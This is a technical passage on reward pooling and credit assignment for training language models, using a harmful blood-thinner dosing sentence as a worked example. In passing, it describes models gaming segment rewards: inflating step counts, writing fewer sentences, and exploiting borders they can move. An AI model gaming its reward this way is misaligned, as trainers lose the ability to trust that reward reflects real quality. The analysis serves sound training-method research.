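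ECPO first applies shrinkage with an assumed noise-to-signal ratio. This matches the Bayesian formula for a prior of fixed strength, but ECPO later divides by a standard deviation, which undoes much of the shrinkage. If every action from a state has been tried the same number of times, the division cancels the shrinkage completely. ECPO's variance-based weight uses measured noise, but a minimum of 0.5 replaces any lower estimate in the states where that minimum applies.

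GACA derives the right formula for combining two estimates but sets its weights with a heuristic of the same form. ForkGRPO also uses a heuristic of this form, with a segment's own squared change in place of the variance across segments. GiGPO and the hindsight method use fixed coefficients, which experimenters can tune but which don't change with the noise.

When each unit has little data, the usual empirical Bayes solution is to estimate the two variances jointly from many units. None of these methods does this across states, although a state may have only a handful of returns, and we saw earlier that even ten scores can leave the best weight almost undetermined. AdaStep's mean-weight default comes closest, but it uses data from other states only when a state's own weight can't be estimated, so its poor result on WebShop doesn't show how full pooling of the variances would perform.

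## When pooling hides a single harmful sentence

Estimating the variances from many units makes the pooling weight more reliable, but the weight then suits the typical unit, so a rare harmful sentence can lose most of its penalty. We can calculate how much it loses using the ten-sentence answer about blood thinners.

### Nine good sentences and one at −4

Suppose each of the nine good sentences has a true value of 0.5, the advice to double the dose has a true value of −4, and the scorer's noise variance is 1. Assume for now that the trainer knows the true mean of the response, 0.05, and the variance of the true values around it, 1.82. The best common weight is then 1.82/2.82, or 0.65.

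| Method | Average reward for the harmful sentence | Its expected squared error | Total for all ten sentences |
|---|---|---|---|
| No pooling | −4 | 1 | 10 |
| Partial pooling (w = 0.65) | −2.6 | 2.5 | 6.5 |
| Complete pooling | +0.05 | 16.4 | 18.2 |

Complete pooling gives the dangerous advice a small positive reward of 0.05. If the trainer multiplies the update by that number, the advice becomes more probable. Subtracting a baseline often prevents this. If the other answers to the prompt contain only good sentences, they average 0.5, so this answer gets an advantage of −0.45. But its nine good sentences also get −0.45. And if the other answers average less than 0.05, the update reinforces the whole answer, including the dangerous advice.

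The harmful sentence scores 4.5 lower than a good sentence but lowers the answer's mean by only 0.45. Averaging reduces the standard deviation of the noise from 1 to 0.32, but the signal-to-noise ratio still falls from 4.5 to 1.4.

Partial pooling does much better, cutting the total error by 35% while still giving the advice a clearly negative reward. However, the error for that sentence rises to two and a half times that of the raw score. The James–Stein guarantee doesn't rule this out because it covers only the total error.

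### A prior learned from many responses

The weight of 0.65 depends on knowing that this particular response contains something unusual. A trainer who estimates the variances from many responses doesn't know that. Suppose 1% of all sentences are harmful, with a true value of −4, and the rest have a true value of 0.5. The overall mean is 0.455 and the between-segment variance is only 0.20, so w falls to 0.17. A measured score of −4 becomes

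0.455 + 0.17 × (−4 − 0.455) = −0.29

Pooling does very well by the usual criterion, reducing the mean squared error per sentence from 1 to 0.17. But about 83% of the remaining error falls on the 1% of sentences that are harmful.

If these scores are the only reward and the trainer subtracts a baseline, a common weight mostly makes the update smaller. Shrinking the scores matters more when the trainer adds another reward. Suppose a separate scorer gives confident, specific advice a bonus of 0.5. The advice to double the dose then gets a total of −3.5 without pooling and +0.21 with pooling.

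Pericchi and Perez (2026), in *Limiting the Shrinkage for the Exceptional by Objective Robust Bayesian Analysis*, discuss this as the "Clemente problem", after the baseball player whose batting average the James–Stein estimator underestimated. They attribute it to combining squared error with a light-tailed prior, under which extreme true values are almost impossible. Under a normal prior, every score moves the same proportion of the way to the mean, however exceptional it is. Assuming a larger between-segment variance doesn't solve the problem, because it also weakens the shrinkage of ordinary scores.

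### Limiting how far a score can move

A simple remedy is to shrink as usual but never move a score more than a fixed distance. Efron and Morris call this a limited translation estimator. For their 18 baseball players, shrinkage without a limit could give a single player an expected squared error as high as 4.60, compared with 1 for the raw score. Limiting the movement to 0.68 noise standard deviations lowered that maximum to 1.52 and kept 80% of the expected reduction in total error. *Empirical Bayes and the James–Stein Estimator* reports that a limit of one standard deviation loses only about 10% of the gain on the baseball data.

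With the stricter limit, Clemente's predicted average rose from .290 to .351, close to his later average of .346. But the limit increased the prediction error for Thurman Munson, who hit .178 at first and .316 afterwards, from 1.08 to 1.49 standard deviations. Munson's low early average was bad luck, like a low score that a noisy scorer gives to a harmless sentence.

In our example, a limit of one standard deviation turns a measured −4 into −3 instead of −0.29. The expected squared error for a harmful sentence falls from 13.8 to about 2, while the average over all sentences rises only from 0.17 to 0.18. But nearly a quarter of ordinary sentences also reach the limit, so more of their noise stays in the reward.

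### Heavy-tailed and horseshoe priors

A heavy-tailed prior has a similar effect without a fixed limit, because it allows for rare, extreme true values. Pericchi and Perez compare three priors with the same quartiles. Under a normal prior, the distance a score moves grows without limit as the score gets further from the mean. Under a double-exponential prior, this distance levels off, much as in a limited translation estimator. Under a Cauchy prior, whose tails are heavier still, it eventually falls toward zero, so a sufficiently extreme score barely moves.

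With the mean and scale estimated from the baseball data, the predicted average for Clemente was .290 with the normal prior, .304 with the double-exponential and .314 with the Cauchy. Total squared error was 1% lower with the double-exponential prior than with the normal one, and 5% lower with the Cauchy. The prediction for Munson again got slightly worse. Two standard model-selection criteria slightly favoured the normal prior, so 18 scores are evidently too few to show much about how heavy the tails should be.

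The horseshoe prior goes further by giving each unit its own weight. It draws each true value from a normal distribution with variance λᵢ²τ², where τ is common to all units and λᵢ is specific to one. With noise variance 1, the weight on a unit's own score is

wᵢ = λᵢ²τ² / (1 + λᵢ²τ²)

The prior for λᵢ is the positive half of a Cauchy distribution, which makes weights near 0 and near 1 more likely than those in between. If τ is 1, about a fifth of the weights are below 0.1 and another fifth are above 0.9. The horseshoe prior is named for the U shape of this distribution of weights. *Horseshoe-Type Shrinkage from Ratio-Generated Priors* (2026) lists the U shape as one of three features that matter, along with heavy tails and a density that rises without limit at zero.

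The horseshoe prior shrinks small scores strongly and leaves large ones almost alone. *Lasso Meets Horseshoe* (2017) contrasts this with the lasso, which corresponds to a double-exponential prior and noticeably shrinks large scores too. A variant in *The Horseshoe+ Estimator of Ultra-Sparse Signals* (2015) has more power to detect large values when they are extremely rare. ForkGRPO's rule also leaves large changes alone.

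These priors treat very good and very bad scores alike. A trainer worried about harm could use a heavy tail only on the negative side, so that unusually high scores would still shrink.

### Ordinary and harmful sentences as two groups

If sentences fall into two groups, a prior can describe both. In our example, 99% of sentences are ordinary, with a value of 0.5, and 1% are harmful, with a value of −4. If the noise standard deviation is 1, a measured score of −4 is about 25,000 times as likely from a harmful sentence as from an ordinary one. Since ordinary sentences are 99 times as common, the odds that this one is harmful are about 252 to 1, so the estimate is close to −4.

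If the noise standard deviation doubles, a harmful sentence is only 12.6 times as likely as an ordinary one to produce the same score. The odds are then about 8 to 1 that the sentence is ordinary, and its estimate is about zero.

| Estimate for a measured score of −4 | Noise standard deviation 1 | Noise standard deviation 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Normal prior | −0.29 | +0.24 |
| Two-group prior | −3.98 | −0.01 |

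With the more precise scorer, the two-group prior also lowers the mean squared error per sentence from 0.17 to 0.03. With the noisier scorer, the error falls only from 0.19 to 0.16, and about half of all harmful sentences get a positive estimate. The shape of the prior matters, but no prior can make up for a scorer that barely separates the groups.

Statisticians developed two-group models for problems such as finding the few active genes among thousands. *Rejoinder* (Efron, 2008) focuses on the local false discovery rate, which is the probability that a unit with a given score is ordinary. The overall false discovery rate is the share of units beyond a threshold that are ordinary. With noise variance 1, if a trainer flags every sentence that scores below −2.77, only about 6% of the flagged sentences are ordinary, but a sentence that scores exactly −2.77 has an even chance of being ordinary.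 Efron endorses using the overall rate to choose which units to flag and the local rate to express how certain each flag is. A trainer could use the local rate to give borderline sentences smaller penalties.

*Comment* (2008), a response to Efron's work, calls it important to estimate how common the unusual units are and how the ordinary units' scores vary. An error in either estimate can change the answer a lot. Suppose the scorer scores one ordinary sentence in a hundred as if it were harmful. A sentence measured at −4 then has only about a 50% chance of being harmful, and its estimate rises from −3.98 to about −1.8. Normally distributed noise would almost never produce such a mistake, but a judge model easily could.

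A trainer may also care more about errors on harmful sentences than on ordinary ones. Pericchi and Perez explain that weighting the squared error by the true value is equivalent to changing the prior. In the two-group model, counting errors on harmful sentences ten times as heavily is the same as multiplying the prior odds of harm by ten. With a noise standard deviation of 2, the estimate for a measured −4 then falls from about zero to −2.0. The share of sentences with a negative estimate rises from 50% to 85% among harmful sentences, but also from 1% to 11% among ordinary ones.

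### Most alarms can be false

The main argument for pooling is that when harmful sentences are rare, unpooled penalties can fall mostly on harmless ones. Suppose a detector flags 95% of harmful sentences and 5% of harmless ones, and 1% of sentences are harmful. Among 10,000 sentences, it flags 95 of the 100 harmful ones and 495 of the 9,900 harmless ones, so only 16% of its flags are right. A response of ten harmless sentences has a 40% chance of at least one false alarm if the errors are independent.

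Pooling makes the judgement about a response more reliable but spreads the penalty over more harmless text. About 9.6% of ten-sentence responses contain a harmful sentence, so a detector with the same error rates for whole responses would be right in 67% of its flags. But if the trainer penalizes every sentence in a flagged response, only 7% of the penalized sentences are harmful, compared with 16% when sentences are judged individually.

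The low accuracy also depends on where the trainer sets the threshold. If the detector's scores are normally distributed with equal variance for harmful and harmless sentences, a stricter threshold would make 84% of its flags correct, but it would catch only 60% of the harmful sentences.

False alarms do lasting damage when they are systematic. Random ones only add noise, because a harmless sentence is penalised 5% of the time and a harmful one 95% of the time, so the average update still strongly favours the harmless sentence. But if the detector always flags certain harmless sentences, such as correct statements about doses, the model learns to avoid them, however much data the trainer collects.

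A second check helps if its errors are independent of the first check's errors. Running another detector with the same error rates on the 590 flagged sentences would leave about 90 harmful and 25 harmless ones, so 78% of the remaining flags would be correct. Two judge models that lack the same medical knowledge would provide much less protection.

### Taking the minimum and separating kinds of error

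Trainers can also change how segment scores combine, so that good sentences can't cancel out a bad one. *Fine-Grained Human Feedback Gives Better Rewards for Language Model Training* (Wu, Hu and colleagues, 2023) describes an early example, fine-grained RLHF, which uses separate reward models for irrelevant or repetitive text, factual errors and missing information. A factual error then lowers the reward at its own sentence even if the answer is otherwise relevant and complete. Separate scores also let trainers set a different pooling weight for each kind of error, which makes sense because some kinds are rarer or harder to detect.

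Another option is to use the lowest segment score. *Stop Summation* (Cheng, Xiong and colleagues, 2025) proposed this for process reward models, defining the value of a point in a solution as the minimum of future rewards instead of their sum. With exact scores, the blood thinner answer would get −4 instead of an average of 0.05, and adding more good sentences wouldn't raise its score.

The minimum is sensitive to noise, however, and more so in long responses. If every sentence has a true value of 0.5 and the noise has a standard deviation of 1, the lowest of ten scores averages −1.04 and the lowest of a hundred averages −2.01. With a standard deviation of 2, the lowest of a hundred averages −4.5, which is below the harmful sentence's true value. A model trained on such a minimum could raise its reward by writing fewer sentences.

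The minimum also affects sentences other than the worst one. If the harmful sentence is the seventh, the lowest score still to come is also −4 for each of the first six sentences, and only the last three are unaffected. A baseline that predicts the value from the text so far can correct this on average, but in any single response the six good sentences may still get much of the penalty.

### Penalizing from the first wrong step

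A trainer can protect everything before the first error instead of spreading the penalty backward. Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026) do this for mathematics problems in *Save the Good Prefix*. Of the 3,000 wrong solutions they examined, 88% began with at least one correct step. On average, the correct opening made up 34% of the solution.

The VPPO method uses a process reward model only to find the first wrong step, which is the first one to score below 0.8, a threshold chosen on a separate benchmark for locating errors. A correct solution earns 1 at every token. In a wrong solution, most of the correct opening earns 0.5 and every other token earns 0. The trainer then subtracts the group's average.

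Suppose two of four solutions are right and the rewarded opening makes up 60% of each wrong one. The right solutions average a reward of 1 per token and the wrong ones average 0.3, so the group average is 0.65. Subtracting this average gives +0.35 to tokens in the right solutions, −0.15 to the rewarded openings and −0.65 to the remaining tokens in the wrong solutions. Liu and colleagues found that raising negative values in the openings to zero worked better for a model that had already learned to follow instructions.

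They compared this with GRPO and with a method that mixes the average step score into the reward for the whole response. The table shows average accuracy on eight mathematics benchmarks:

| Model | GRPO | Average step score added | VPPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B-Base | 33.7% | 31.8% | 35.4% |
| Qwen3-8B-Base | 36.6% | 35.2% | 38.0% |
| Qwen3-4B | 42.9% | 39.8% | 44.8% |

Adding the average step score made all three models perform worse than they did with GRPO, while using the same kind of scorer only to locate the error made them perform better. False alarms also do less harm in VPPO because it checks for errors only in solutions already known to be wrong. A false alarm can deny credit to some correct steps, but GRPO would have penalized those steps anyway.

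The first version rewarded the whole correct opening, and the model learned to split its work into many more steps. Liu and colleagues reduced this by leaving the end of the opening unrewarded. A model that can influence segment boundaries therefore has another way to gain reward without improving its answers.

VPPO is a poor fit for our harmful sentence for two reasons. It leaves solutions with a correct final answer alone, so it would not penalize a bad sentence in a highly rated answer. It also penalizes everything after the first error, which makes sense in a proof, where later steps usually depend on earlier ones, but the three sentences after the dosage advice may be sound.

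A model that is told where its error is still has to work out what to write instead. Yang, Bai and colleagues (2026), in *InT*, asked a 4-billion-parameter model to compare its failed solutions with reference solutions, find the first error and write one replacement step. On 334 problems that the model had failed in 128 attempts, the success rate was 0.071% when it continued from the wrong step. Removing that step and trying again raised the rate only to 0.073%, while adding the replacement step raised it to 1.56%. Replacement steps written without a reference solution raised it only to 0.17%. Before starting reinforcement learning, the researchers trained the model to write the replacement steps. For harmful advice, the equivalent would be a corrected sentence, which a doctor could often write more easily than a whole new answer.

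Shi, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *R3L*, combine the two ideas for agents. The model diagnoses where a run went wrong and tries again from that turn with written guidance. Training then removes the guidance and updates the model only on the turns where the two attempts differ. The trainer multiplies the advantages of successful attempts by three. Shi and colleagues argue that penalties alone spread probability over many other actions, few of which are good.

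### Penalizing or rewarding selected segments

DASH, the method in *Know When to Stop* (Lee, Dai and colleagues, 2026), comes closer to penalizing a fault inside a successful response. Reasoning models often state an answer, reconsider and state another. DASH splits the reasoning into segments that each end at a stated answer. A segment gets positive credit if that answer is correct and negative credit if it is wrong, even when the final answer is right. This requires no trained scorer because the trainer already has the correct answer.

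Adding DASH to GRPO raised average accuracy on four mathematics benchmarks from 56.95% to 57.48%, and adding it to a variant that doesn't divide by the standard deviation raised accuracy from 58.13% to 59.45%. On two other models, the gains over GRPO were 1.5 and 4.1 points. However, DASH also gives partial credit to a whole response that reached the right answer and then abandoned it. Without this partial credit, accuracy fell to 54.6%, below plain GRPO, so the segment penalties didn't help on their own in that test.

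In *Targeting Pivotal Decisions for Credit Assignment in Agentic Reinforcement Learning*, Jung, Ramesh and colleagues (2026) test a suspected segment before changing its credit. A judge model compares successful and failed runs of the same task and picks up to four consecutive turns that may explain a success. The trainer then samples eight continuations from just before those turns and eight from just after. If the continuations from after the turns succeed more often, the trainer adds the difference in success rate to the segment's advantage.

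This method, PROVER, raised average success on three agent tasks from 54.1% under GRPO to 59.4% with a 2-billion-parameter model, and from 60.1% to 64.4% with a 4-billion-parameter model. Giving GRPO the same number of extra rollouts didn't help. The larger model averaged only 59.7% when the trainer tested randomly chosen segments instead of the judge's choices. On one task, 20% of the random segments tested showed an increase, compared with 62% of the judge's choices. Using the judge's verdicts directly as credit gave 54.3% for the smaller model and 62.3% for the larger one. These scores average three evaluation runs, so they may not reflect how much separate training runs would differ.

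PROVER discards negative estimates of a segment's effect. Suppose a quarter of the runs in a group succeed, so each successful run has an advantage of 0.75. If a segment in one of them lowers the measured chance of success from 60% to 30%, it still gets the full 0.75. Keeping only positive estimates also rewards segments that have no effect. At a 50% chance of success, noise in the eight continuations would give such a segment an average bonus of about 0.10.

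The same design could work in reverse for harm. A judge would pick the sentence most likely to be dangerous, and a more careful check would decide whether to penalize it. This would concentrate the careful checks on a small group of sentences in which harm is much more common than 1%. The check would have to assess the danger directly, because continuing the answer can't help detect harm that the final score doesn't reflect.

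### Harm in a combination of sentences

Some harm comes only from a combination of sentences. Suppose the answer about blood thinners says "Take the missed dose as soon as you remember" and later "Take your next dose at the usual time". Both sentences are common in sound advice, but a patient who remembers late could take two doses within an hour if the answer doesn't warn against it. Scoring each sentence alone would miss this problem, and neither a heavy-tailed prior nor taking the minimum score can recover a penalty that is missing from every score.

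A scorer that reads the preceding text can penalize the sentence that completes the combination. But that penalty may be wrong, because the next sentence could contain the missing warning. The scorer has to reach the end of the answer to determine that the warning is missing, and the omission doesn't belong to any one sentence.

Replacing sentences one at a time, as S2T-RLHF does, can reveal some pairs of sentences that are dangerous only together. Changing either sentence would remove the danger, so each would appear responsible for all of it, and the trainer would have to divide the penalty between them to avoid counting it twice. The test fails when an answer repeats the same dangerous advice in two places, because changing one leaves the other. Testing pairs would catch this, but a ten-sentence answer has 45 pairs. If each pair had a 5% false-alarm rate and errors were independent, about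 90% of harmless ten-sentence answers would get at least one false alarm.

A score for the whole response avoids this search. *SD-GRPO* (Kim, Lee and colleagues, 2026) provides some related evidence from models that describe images. It scores each part of a description against its own reference text and compares that score with those for the same part of the other responses in the group. When the parts described unrelated images, separate rewards beat a single reward by 1.2 to 2.8 points on a measure of similarity to the reference. When the parts were captions for a scientific figure and shared context, an equal mixture of separate and whole-response rewards did better than either alone.

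The whole-response part of such a mixture can penalize a dangerous combination but can't identify which sentences form it. The segment part can hide how severe an error is, because Kim and colleagues divide by the standard deviation across the group. If one of eight responses has a worse seventh sentence and the other seven are equally good, that sentence gets an advantage of −2.65 whether its fault is a clumsy phrase or a dangerous dose. A trainer who wants severe harm to count for more should therefore subtract the mean without dividing, as their second version does.

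## Choosing the segments, the pooling target and the strength

A trainer who pools segment rewards has to decide where each segment ends, what value to pull its score toward, and how strongly to pull it. Several papers compare ways of placing segment boundaries. There is less direct evidence on the target and the strength, so we rely more on statistical theory for those choices.

### Where to put the borders

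The best segment length depends on how much harm each extra boundary does. Yin and colleagues, whose reward model scores segments directly, tried entropy thresholds of 1.5, 1.75, 2.0 and 2.25. The three higher thresholds, which produced segments averaging 10 to 22 tokens, did much better than 1.5, which produced the shortest segments.

Gao, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Segment-Aligned Policy Optimization for Multi-Modal Reasoning*, cut the text more finely. They train models that reason about images, using a critic that predicts success only at segment borders. They place these borders at the tokens with the highest entropy. Accuracy on geometry problems peaked when they cut at 30% of tokens, which makes the average segment about three tokens long. Adding a border requires no new samples here because the critic estimates its value.

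Borders require more computation when each one involves sampling. *SHAPE* (Ai, Shan and colleagues, 2026) stops a mathematical solution at each border and has the model answer immediately several times, using at most 16 tokens per answer. Accuracy rose as the number of segments increased from one to eight, then levelled off at 16 and 24 while the computation kept growing. The trained 1.5-billion-parameter model averages about 4,200 tokens per test problem, so eight segments would be roughly 500 tokens each.

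The position of the borders matters too. Guo and colleagues argue against cutting at every written step, because some steps contain no uncertain tokens and others contain so many that their credit mixes several decisions. Gao and colleagues compared four rules on a 7-billion-parameter model. The table includes their results for GRPO and for the model before training:

| Border rule | Geo3K | LogicVista | MathVerse |
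|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 42.60% | 39.15% | 30.58% |
| GRPO, no segments | 51.58% | 45.86% | 44.80% |
| Line breaks | 41.60% | 46.09% | 42.13% |
| Steps the model must number | 41.60% | 48.10% | 42.77% |
| A fixed count of improbable tokens | 44.43% | 44.97% | 41.62% |
| High-entropy tokens | 52.75% | 47.30% | 45.81% |

Only the entropy rule beat GRPO on all three benchmarks, so poorly placed borders can cancel the benefit of using segments. The entropy rule's eight-point lead over the next-best border rule on Geo3K is probably inflated, because Gao and colleagues also used the Geo3K test problems to compare different shares of tokens to cut at.

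In the ForkGRPO test described earlier, Jia and colleagues gained 1.06 points when they chose punctuation breaks by entropy instead of at random. Random punctuation breaks beat breaks at fixed positions by only 0.15 points, which is within the variation between training runs, so punctuation didn't clearly help on its own.

Other comparisons found smaller differences. When Ai and colleagues removed the entropy rule, their score fell by only 0.3 points on the 2024 AIME, a 30-problem mathematics competition. On the same competition, *Generative Adversarial Reasoner* (2025) reports 58.7% with fixed-length windows, 61.3% with line breaks and words such as "Wait" plus limits on segment length, and 61.6% when a language model chose the borders. The last option took 35 hours of training instead of 19. In *GRPO-VPS* (2026), adaptive borders led to higher accuracy and shorter responses than six equal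 segments, even though they produced fewer segments. Gong and colleagues found that splitting every 200 tokens, at line breaks or at improbable tokens sped up learning compared with PPO at λ = 1, and that improbable tokens worked best. The result for 200-token segments is less certain because equal lengths had shown no gain in their preliminary experiments.

Segments of equal length never performed best in these tests. For prose and mathematics, a reasonable default is to split at punctuation where the model is uncertain. The threshold may need adjusting for each model, since Gong and colleagues found that the same probability threshold gives shorter segments in larger models. Computing the borders with a frozen copy of the model, as Yin and colleagues do, is also safer, because a model that can move its own borders may learn to exploit them.

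Agents have natural borders at turns and tool calls. *SHARPO* (Du, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) uses tags to separate an agent's reasoning from its actions. It measures how much more probable each token becomes when the model can also see a successful run of the same task. It then averages this change over each segment and uses the average to scale the advantage of all the segment's tokens by the same factor. The success rate on ALFWorld was 84% to 85%, compared with about 78% for a similar method that uses a separate factor for each token. On WebShop, it was 75%, compared with 67% to 69%. This suggests that pooling within an action helps, but the methods also differ in how they adjust for segment length.

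### Refusals, citations and lines of code

Pooling toward a common mean assumes that segments are exchangeable, but a refusal, a citation and a line of code are not. The value of a refusal depends mostly on the prompt, because refusing is useful only when the request is dangerous. Looking up a citation shows, with little noise, whether it supports the claim. The value of a line of code depends on the rest of the program, since one wrong index can make every test fail.

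These segments differ in their average value, in how much their values vary and in how accurately a scorer can measure them. Pooling them all toward one mean would raise a false citation's score toward that of the good prose around it, and weighting all their scores equally would treat a checked fact as no more reliable than a judge's opinion about style.

Zhang checked 42 credit-assignment papers in full and found that 20 propose a mechanism that explicitly handles different types of unit, such as tokens, tool calls and messages. The 42 papers are not a random sample, so the share across the field may differ. Zhang recommends testing what happens when a method ignores these types or uses the wrong unit.

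### What to pull the scores toward

Zero is the natural target for changes in the chance of success. Pooling toward the response mean reduces the signal to later segments. Quality scores can avoid this problem if they are pooled toward means learned from other responses. These means can depend on the segment's position, as in Yin and colleagues' normalization, or on its type.

*TRIAGE* (2026) provides the most direct evidence on segment types. A judge model labels each of an agent's actions as decisive progress (1), useful exploration (0.5), no progress (−0.1) or regression (−0.5). The trainer multiplies the constant in parentheses by 0.2 or 0.4 and adds it to the GRPO advantage. The paper proves that if a correction can depend only on the type, the best one is the average difference between the true advantage and the GRPO advantage for segments of that type. Its fixed constants are a guess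 at those averages.

A correction that depends only on a segment's type can't remove the luck in the outcome. Suppose exploration segments have a true advantage of 0.05, but GRPO gives them +1 in half of all cases and −1 in the other half. The ideal corrections are −0.95 and +1.05, but a type-only correction must be the same in both cases, and the best single value is their average, 0.05. This reduces the mean squared error only from 1.0025 to 1.

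The method still raised success rates when the judge was good enough. The table shows results for a 7-billion-parameter model. The ALFWorld and WebShop figures are averages over ten training runs, and the search figures come from single runs.

| Source of the type labels | ALFWorld | Search questions | WebShop |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (GRPO) | 79.6% | 43.3% | 70.1% |
| Judge that answers without reasoning | 76.8% | 45.0% | 65.4% |
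| Judge that reasons first | 83.1% | 46.4% | 73.5% |
| Judge that reasons and cites evidence | 87.5% | 48.1% | 77.2% |

On ALFWorld and WebShop, labels from the weakest judge were worse than no labels. A trainer should prefer segment types that a program can recognize, such as citations and code, or check the judge's labels against human labels.

Shrinking toward a type's mean is different from subtracting that mean. Zhu, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Stratified GRPO*, group an agent's runs by the number of searches and subtract each group's own mean reward. Let pₖ be the chance that the model makes k searches and μₖ the average reward when it does. The gradient of the expected reward is

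Σ pₖ ∇μₖ + Σ μₖ ∇pₖ

The first sum improves the model's performance at each number of searches, and the second makes the numbers of searches that work better more common. Zhu and colleagues prove that their expected update contains only terms in ∇μₖ. If runs with one search succeed 60% of the time and runs with none succeed 20% of the time, this update does not encourage searching.

The paper calls the difference between the groups' means a bias, but it is the signal from which the model learns which strategy to choose. Removing it can still help early in training, when the model has not yet learned to use several searches well and would otherwise abandon them. The paper's method mixes the grouped advantage with the ordinary one, which restores some of the missing signal, and this mixture beat GRPO by up to 11.3 points.

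For text, shrinking the score of each refusal toward the average for refusals keeps the general penalty for refusing harmless requests in the reward, whereas subtracting that average from each score would remove the penalty.

### Adding a level for types

A three-level model can use both the response mean and the type. Let μ be the response mean. The means of the types vary around μ with variance ω², segments vary around their type's mean with variance τ², and scores have noise variance σ². If a type has n segments with an average score of ȳ, the estimate of its mean is

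m = μ + v(ȳ − μ), where v = ω² / (ω² + (τ² + σ²)/n)

The estimate for a segment with score y is then m + w(y − m), with the usual w = τ²/(τ² + σ²).

Suppose μ is 0.5, ω² is 1, τ² is 0.5 and σ² is 1. A response has three citations, which score −0.6, −1.0 and −1.4. Their average of −1.0 gets a weight of 0.67, so m is −0.5. A model without types would use a total between-segment variance of 1.5 and a weight of 0.6:

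| Citation score | Without types | With types |
|---|---|---|
| −0.6 | −0.16 | −0.53 |
| −1.0 | −0.40 | −0.67 |
| −1.4 | −0.64 | −0.80 |

All three estimates fall because each bad citation is evidence about the others. If the response had only the citation that scored −1.4, both models would estimate −0.64. Estimating a type's mean within a response therefore helps only when the response has at least two segments of that type.

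Estimating ω² also requires enough types, even when there are many segments. With four types, a 95% interval for the variance of their means runs from about 0.3 to 14 times the estimate. Gelman advised using an informative prior when there are fewer than about five groups. A simpler option is to calculate each type's mean from hundreds of other responses and treat it as known.

Agent training already uses nested groups. *Hierarchy-of-Groups Policy Optimization for Long-Horizon Agentic Tasks* (2026) groups turns from the same state, as GiGPO does, then forms smaller groups of turns that also share more of their recent history. It combines the advantages from all levels and gives more weight to groups with more shared history. Comparisons within those groups are fairer, but they can be noisier because fewer turns qualify.

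### Measuring the strength

A trainer can measure a scorer's noise by scoring the same segments twice. Half the average squared difference between the two scores estimates σ². The variance of the two-score averages estimates τ² + σ²/2, so subtracting σ²/2 leaves τ². Suppose the average squared difference for 200 citations is 1.2 and their two-score averages have a variance of 0.75. Then σ² is 0.6 and τ² is 0.45. The best weight is 0.45/1.05 = 0.43 for a single score and 0.45/0.75 = 0.60 for the average of two.

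The weight for a single score equals the correlation between the two rounds of scoring, so its precision is easy to judge. A correlation of 0.43 has a standard error of about 0.06 with 200 unrelated segments and about 0.26 with ten.

Errors that both rounds share look like real differences between segments, so they make the weight too high. Using a different judge model for the second round reveals some of these errors.

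If values come from sampled continuations, the trainer can calculate their noise from the success rates. With M continuations and an observed success rate p, the noise variance of a value is about p(1 − p)/(M − 1). A segment that starts at 7 successes out of 8 and ends at 5 out of 8 has a credit of −0.25 with a noise variance of 0.016 + 0.033 = 0.049. If the average squared credit over many segments is 0.09 and the average noise variance is 0.05, the true credits have a variance of about 0.04, and the best common weight is 0.04/0.09 = 0.44. Wang and colleagues separate real differences from luck in a similar way.

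The noise estimate for a single segment is unreliable. When the true chance of success is 90%, all eight continuations succeed 43% of the time, which makes the measured noise zero. The faster version of ForkGRPO makes this problem worse because it samples four continuations first and adds four more only where the results differ. At a 90% chance of success, the first four agree about two-thirds of the time. Averaging the noise over many segments with similar success rates is better than estimating it from one.

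For agents, giving the model the same text again may not recreate the same situation, because a web page or database may have changed. Zhang recommends repeating supposedly identical branches to measure the noise this adds. He also shows that when a hidden condition influences both the action and the result, it may be impossible to tell from past runs whether an action helped. For example, an agent may retry a command only when a server is failing, which makes retrying look harmful. Restoring the full state before trying each action avoids this problem.

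### A procedure

1. Decide how the score will enter the update. If it is only a baseline, minimize its squared error, as in the section on pooling across prompts. If it acts as a reward, continue.
2. Place borders where a claim or action is complete and, for sampled values, where the model is uncertain. Let the cost of each border limit their number.
3. List the segment types that a program or a tested judge can recognize.
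4. Use zero as the target for changes in the chance of success. For quality scores, use the type's mean from other responses.
5. Rescore a few hundred segments of each type, or sample more continuations after them. Calculate σ², τ² and w for each type, and combine similar types if there are too few segments.
6. Handle rare, severe errors with a separate check or an outlier-protecting prior.
7. Test the choices as described below, and repeat the measurements as the model changes.

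**A long proof with a checkable answer.** Suppose the proof has 8,000 tokens, split into eight equal segments. Sampling eight continuations from the start of each segment would take about 288,000 tokens if every continuation brought the proof to the same total length. The immediate answers that Ai and colleagues use would take only about 1,000 tokens, but they measure the model's chance of answering correctly at that point, which may stay close to zero through most of a sound derivation.

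Since the target is zero, weights are useful only if they differ between segments, for example because the noise varies with position. If the chance of success is 50% early in a response and 95% late, the noise variance of a credit is 0.0625 early and about 0.012 late. If true credits had a variance of 0.0225 everywhere, the weights would be 0.26 for early segments and 0.65 for late ones. But late segments usually change the outcome less, so their true credits vary less. If the true variances are 0.04 early and 0.005 late, early segments should get slightly more weight than late ones (0.39 compared with 0.30). Weights that depend only on position change the size of a segment's average update but not its direction.

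For a medical reply with one possibly dangerous sentence, the segments should be whole sentences, scored by a judge that has read the entire reply. Cutting at commas could separate "Take the missed dose now" from "unless it is nearly time for the next one". Useful segment types include dosing instructions, warnings and explanations.

Suppose every type has a mean of 0.5. Dosing instructions make up a tenth of all sentences and have τ² = 2 and σ² = 1, while the others have τ² = 0.2 and σ² = 0.5. A dosing instruction that scores −3 gets an estimate of −1.83 with its own type's weight of 0.67. With a common weight of 0.41 for all sentences, the estimate is only −0.93.

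Even −1.83 may be too weak a penalty for a dangerous dose. The trainer should also check dosing instructions against a reliable drug reference and give confirmed errors their full penalty, without pooling. It still needs a separate score for the whole reply to detect missing warnings and dangerous combinations of sentences.

### Checks that would reveal a wrong choice

The trainer can test the pooling by calculating pooled estimates from one set of scores and measuring their error against new scores of the same segments. Noise in the new scores barely affects the ranking of the methods, as in the split-sample test by Wang and colleagues. If the unpooled scores predict the new scores better than the pooled estimates do, the pooling is too strong. The trainer should report the error separately for each segment type.

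The new scores have to be independent of the old ones. Jia and colleagues compared success rates estimated from fewer continuations with estimates from 32. The average difference fell from 0.29 with two continuations to 0.07 with eight, but the samples overlapped, so the real errors are somewhat larger.

**Fixed and shuffled weights.** Measured weights should lead to better training than any fixed weight from 0 to 1, and better training than the same weights shuffled across segments. If shuffling makes no difference, the weights probably don't help identify which scores to trust. Both tests need several training runs, since two similar runs can easily differ by a few points. Shuffling the type labels tests the choice of types in the same way.

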